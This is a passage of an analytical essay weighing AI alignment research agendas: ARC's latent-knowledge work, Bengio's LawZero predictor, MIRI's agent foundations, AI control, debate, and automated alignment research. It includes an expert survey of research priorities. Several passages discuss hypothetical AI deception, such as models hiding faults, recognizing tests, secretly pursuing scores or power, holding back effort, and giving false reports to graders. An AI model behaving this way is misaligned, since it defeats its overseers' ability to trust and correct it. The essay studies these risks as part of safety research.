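Earlier in 2021, Christiano wrote that he didn't know whether models that predict human answers were a core difficulty of alignment or a fairly unimportant special case. By December, he and his colleagues were calling latent knowledge central.

Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons for prioritizing the problem. Searching for plans by their predicted results may prove very effective, and if it does, somebody will probably build systems that do it, even if more careful developers decide not to. Honest answers would let people use the same search without rewarding plans that fool the sensors. The questions could also be simple, because the vault's owners don't have to understand how someone tampered with the camera as long as they learn that the picture is false. Christiano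 and colleagues thought that answers to such narrow questions might even be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful AI system.

If they are right about that last point, a solution would solve a large part of alignment. But even a central problem can be a poor use of additional funding if nobody can make progress on it. Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress or clearly understand why the problem was hard. ARC has since postponed the work closest to the vault problem.

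In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts chose the areas they knew from a list of 105 and rated each one's importance and tractability separately, on a scale of 1 to 5. A high score for importance meant that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A high score for tractability meant that spending about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

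| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and related abilities | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 8 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, a form of scalable oversight | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.9 | 9 |

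The experts considered latent knowledge important but hard to advance with that much money. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1, an average of eight would have a standard error of about 0.35, so the small differences in importance mean little. The gap of about one point in tractability between latent knowledge and monitoring is more likely to be real. But different people rated different areas, and they may have favored their own. The two-year limit also counts against slow research, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that latent knowledge probably needs a larger, multi-year program.

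The experts ranked "implicit bias of optimization algorithms" near the bottom, which is a problem for the argument from shared need. This field studies which solution training produces when many fit the data equally well, which is close to the question the honesty agendas share. The experts may have thought the field too far from practical use, or may not have connected it with honesty.

### Repairing present systems or replacing them

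Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody, including him, can guarantee that present methods will fail. He objects that developers find a bad behavior, train it away and wait for the next one, while models get better at recognizing tests. Eventually developers may be unable to distinguish a repaired model from one that hides the fault. He would rather change the training. Trying this would cost a fraction of what companies already spend, so he thinks the field should fund it alongside present methods.

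Wiblin gave a hypothetical example to make the opposing case. If the risk of disaster is 50% and fixing the most reckless practices would cut it to 10%, those fixes would reduce the risk by 40 percentage points. A perfect design that then removed the remaining risk would reduce it by only 10 points. Bengio replied that the second step is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale, and that people should try both anyway.

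These totals don't determine where the next dollar should go. Suppose a new design has a 10% chance of arriving in time and working, and would then remove whatever risk the repairs leave. It lowers the expected risk by one percentage point if the repairs leave a 10% risk, and by four points if they leave 40%. So its value depends heavily on how well the repairs work, and Bengio is more pessimistic about them than most people at the companies.

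He also says that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable. This is a reason to spend more on safety overall, but it isn't a basis for ranking the agendas, because no one can yet show that any of them would bring the risk below 1%.

### Theory before machines

MIRI once argued that theory had to come first. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) looked for problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help with aligned systems in particular, and that people couldn't safely leave to AI.

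Honest prediction easily meets the last of these conditions, since nobody could trust a deceptive system's research on honesty. It does less well on the condition that the work should help aligned systems in particular. Bengio expects his design to reason better than current models, and he considers this an advantage because companies would then want it. By MIRI's standard, speeding up AI in general is a drawback, although Soares and Fallenstein conceded that some of their own topics might speed it up too.

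One argument for the importance of theory uses chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but designers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating and could judge whether to trust them. The Bayesian posterior has the same role in LawZero's design.

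Even unfinished theory can be useful to other agendas, since MIRI's early list also included problems that later work on honest predictors took up. One was ontology identification, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrated by asking how to score a system on the amount of diamond in the world. Seven years later, ARC used a diamond in a vault as its own example. Another problem on the list was how a reasoner should choose a prior when it is part of the world it predicts.

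However, companies built very capable systems before anyone had worked out the theory, using methods that nobody fully understands, as Soares and Fallenstein had warned might happen. MIRI's January 2024 strategy update put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which MIRI thought very unlikely to succeed in time. This is compatible with its old view about theory, since a halt to AI development would give theorists more time.

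### Work that developers can use

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists practical work that researchers could do now to help AI developers make future systems safe. The suggestions come from members of the company's alignment team and range from testing models' abilities to reading their internal activity. Honesty is one of several topics under scalable oversight. The list presents it as one promising direction among many and doesn't rank them.

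Like ARC, Anthropic worries that a capable model may learn to repeat its overseers' mistakes. Better oversight would help. Honest answers might also have a recognizable structure inside the model, and developers could then identify them without knowing which answers are right. Anthropic would look for that structure by experiment rather than require a method that works in every conceivable case.

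The list also includes *AI control*, which means surrounding a model with safeguards strong enough to prevent a catastrophe even if the model tries to cause one. Developers can do this without solving honesty, so it is useful sooner. But it works only while models cannot get around the safeguards, whereas an honest predictor is supposed to keep working after that.

UK AISI ranks honesty higher. It considers honesty, at least in some domains, a likely requirement for safe superintelligence, and wants to achieve it early because people could then use honest systems to study the rest of alignment without fear of sabotage. It pursues honesty through scalable oversight, so it does not see them as competing priorities. It favors this route partly because planning a full safety argument for debate produces many separate, well-defined problems, which it thinks could occupy ten times as many theorists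 as now work on alignment.

Some of this work may be useful even if debate fails. A commenter who didn't expect debate to succeed still thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving. A member of the team replied that the exercise had already changed their own priorities, because they now thought exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than they had previously believed.

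### Having AI systems do the research

AI companies plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. *Training AI to do alignment research*, a 2025 forum post, defends this plan and doubts that superintelligence will require methods for eliciting latent knowledge. Its author thinks people only need to build AI researchers that are about as capable as the best human ones, try to do their job, and can keep themselves aligned as they improve.

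Developers would grade these systems on how well they gather and weigh evidence, using questions that graders have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrollment. Developers could also withhold everything published after 2020 and check whether the systems rediscover later results. For an important decision, such as whether to release a model, several systems trained in slightly different ways would do the equivalent of many months of research and report a joint answer.

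The plan still depends on someone trusting that answer. The author accepts that the plan fails if the systems secretly pursue high scores or power, and wants safety researchers to concentrate on detecting and preventing this in systems near human ability. The plan therefore makes worst-case theory about superhuman models less urgent than finding out whether today's models report what they believe, which current lie detectors can't establish with much confidence.

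Critics expect "slop", meaning research with subtle flaws that people can hardly distinguish from good work. One defender of the plan replied that AI systems can help a great deal before anyone trusts them completely. Systems that carry out week-long machine-learning tasks but have no interesting ideas might make safety research five to ten times as fast. If AI systems do a share *s* of the work in no time at all, the speed-up is

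1 / (1 − *s*)

so a fivefold speed-up requires them to take over 80% of the work, and a tenfold speed-up 90%. A critic answered that the real share would have to be above 90%, because people lose time explaining tasks and finding mistakes, and doubted that so much of alignment consists of such tasks.

Recent figures show that automation is well underway. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. OpenAI reported the same month that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Neither figure measures whether the agents would report honestly on work that nobody can check.

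People who hold these views mostly agree that this kind of honesty is needed. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that people can't safely delegate any AI problem to a system with reasons to deceive them. UK AISI adds that honesty is necessary but not sufficient, because an honest AI researcher could still be wrong. Bengio asks companies not to let an AI system they don't trust design its successors. If automated research is close, honest reporting is urgent, and the agendas have to be judged by how soon they can provide it.

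### Whether a new design would come too late

A new design may lose this competition by taking too long. In reply to Wiblin, Bengio said he wants a plan that has something to offer whenever time runs out. The contextualized data would come first, along with a small guardrail, perhaps made by fine-tuning an existing model. An agent with mathematical guarantees would come later and "might take more years than months." Companies could add the guardrail to the monitors they already use, which would lower the risk somewhat and leave more time to build the agent. He thinks it would be irrational not to try, even with no guarantee of success.

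This is a good reason to fund a trial, but the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, so they don't cover the early version, which is a fine-tuned guardrail. Experiments would have to show whether it works. Bengio plans two kinds. In one, researchers would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would fine-tune a larger model in stages and see whether it becomes more honest without becoming less capable. LawZero has already found that loss of capability is hard to measure in the second kind. Most of the open models it tried get worse benchmark scores after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers fitted them too closely to the benchmarks.

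OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If both organizations keep to their schedules, LawZero's guardrail could be available first, but the full agent probably wouldn't be.

LawZero has far more money than when it started. It launched with $30 million and more than 15 researchers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). Be Giant gives the launch funding as $40 million. These are probably the same sum in different currencies, since *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) specifies US dollars, and US$30 million was then worth about C$41 million. In February 2026, LawZero was starting a campaign to expand to more than 200 staff, according to *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026). In September, LawZero (2026) announced that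 Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, about seven times its launch funding.

Bengio had said in April that a proof of concept would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions. He thinks companies' attention is scarcer than their money, because firms racing one another can't spare staff for an unfamiliar method. Wiblin suggested that a company that has fallen behind might have more reason to bet on one, and Bengio thought the same of a group of governments. The Canadian and German funding fits that idea, but it is weaker evidence that the design is promising, because governments have other motives. Canada's AI minister, for example, describes the investment as strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity" (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

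Funding one agenda doesn't have to deprive another of money. Canada also joined a British-led fund for alignment research in 2025. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that Bengio would serve on the project's advisory board.

### The agendas compared

| Agenda | What it depends on | What partial success is worth | Main cost | Time to a usable result |
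|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's explanations of networks | Explanations that people can find for trained networks | Better estimates of rare failures | Theorists' time | Unknown |
| LawZero's predictor | A workable training objective, and dangerous predictors being rare | A guardrail without guarantees | Hundreds of millions of dollars, then billions | 2027 for first products, probably years for an agent |
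| Debate and other scalable oversight | Judges who can recognize the better argument, and models that don't hold back | More accurate answers from ordinary training | Extra training and human judgment | Modest gains already |
| Agent foundations | Enough time to finish the theory | Concepts that other agendas can use | Theorists' time | Unknown |
| AI systems doing alignment research | Honest reports from systems near human ability | Faster experiments | Computing power and careful checking | Some help already |

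Two of these agendas already offer some benefit, and they fit most easily into what companies do now. Their early gains are little evidence of how well they will work on very capable models, since a method can raise accuracy on mathematics problems and still fail once a model understands its judge better than the judge understands it. ARC and MIRI aimed at that later stage from the start, so a ranking based on expected benefits over the next two years will nearly always put them last. LawZero is in between, because its early product resembles existing monitors but its long-term plan is different.

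Hiring a few more theorists at ARC would hardly affect anyone else's budget. Training LawZero's predictor at full scale would require as much computing power as training a leading commercial model, and using it to monitor an equally capable agent could roughly double the bill. It therefore makes sense to set a lower standard for funding the theory than for funding the full-scale predictor, and to wait for the results of the small experiments before paying for it.

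### What would change the rankings

Some of the disagreement is about facts. People don't know how much risk will remain after repairs to present systems, when AI systems will be able to do most alignment research, or whether LawZero's training makes a model more honest than ordinary training does. Experiments could settle the question about LawZero's training within a year or two, and events may settle the other two.

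But people who agreed on all these facts could still rank the agendas differently, because they might tolerate different amounts of risk. ARC has looked for methods that work in the worst case, whereas *Training AI to do alignment research* treats AI researchers as good enough if they reach better conclusions than the people they replace. Bengio's refusal to accept a 1% risk is also a judgment that no experiment could refute.

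The case for relying on automated research would be much weaker if AI systems rediscovered results withheld from them but gave false reports wherever their graders were mistaken. Developers would then need something like ARC's or LawZero's methods before automating the research. Those methods would matter less if the reports stayed honest as the systems became more capable than their graders.

Bengio's case would be weaker if his training objective improved honesty no more than cheaper methods, such as rewarding models for confessing. It would be stronger if companies kept finding new kinds of deception in models they had already fixed. UK AISI would have reason to give debate a lower priority, while still giving honesty a high one, if most of the important questions had no stable argument that a judge could follow. ARC's work would deserve more money if ARC could explain a trained network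 well enough to predict a failure that ordinary tests had missed. The most important change for agent foundations would be an international halt to AI development, which would give theorists the time that MIRI thinks they lack.
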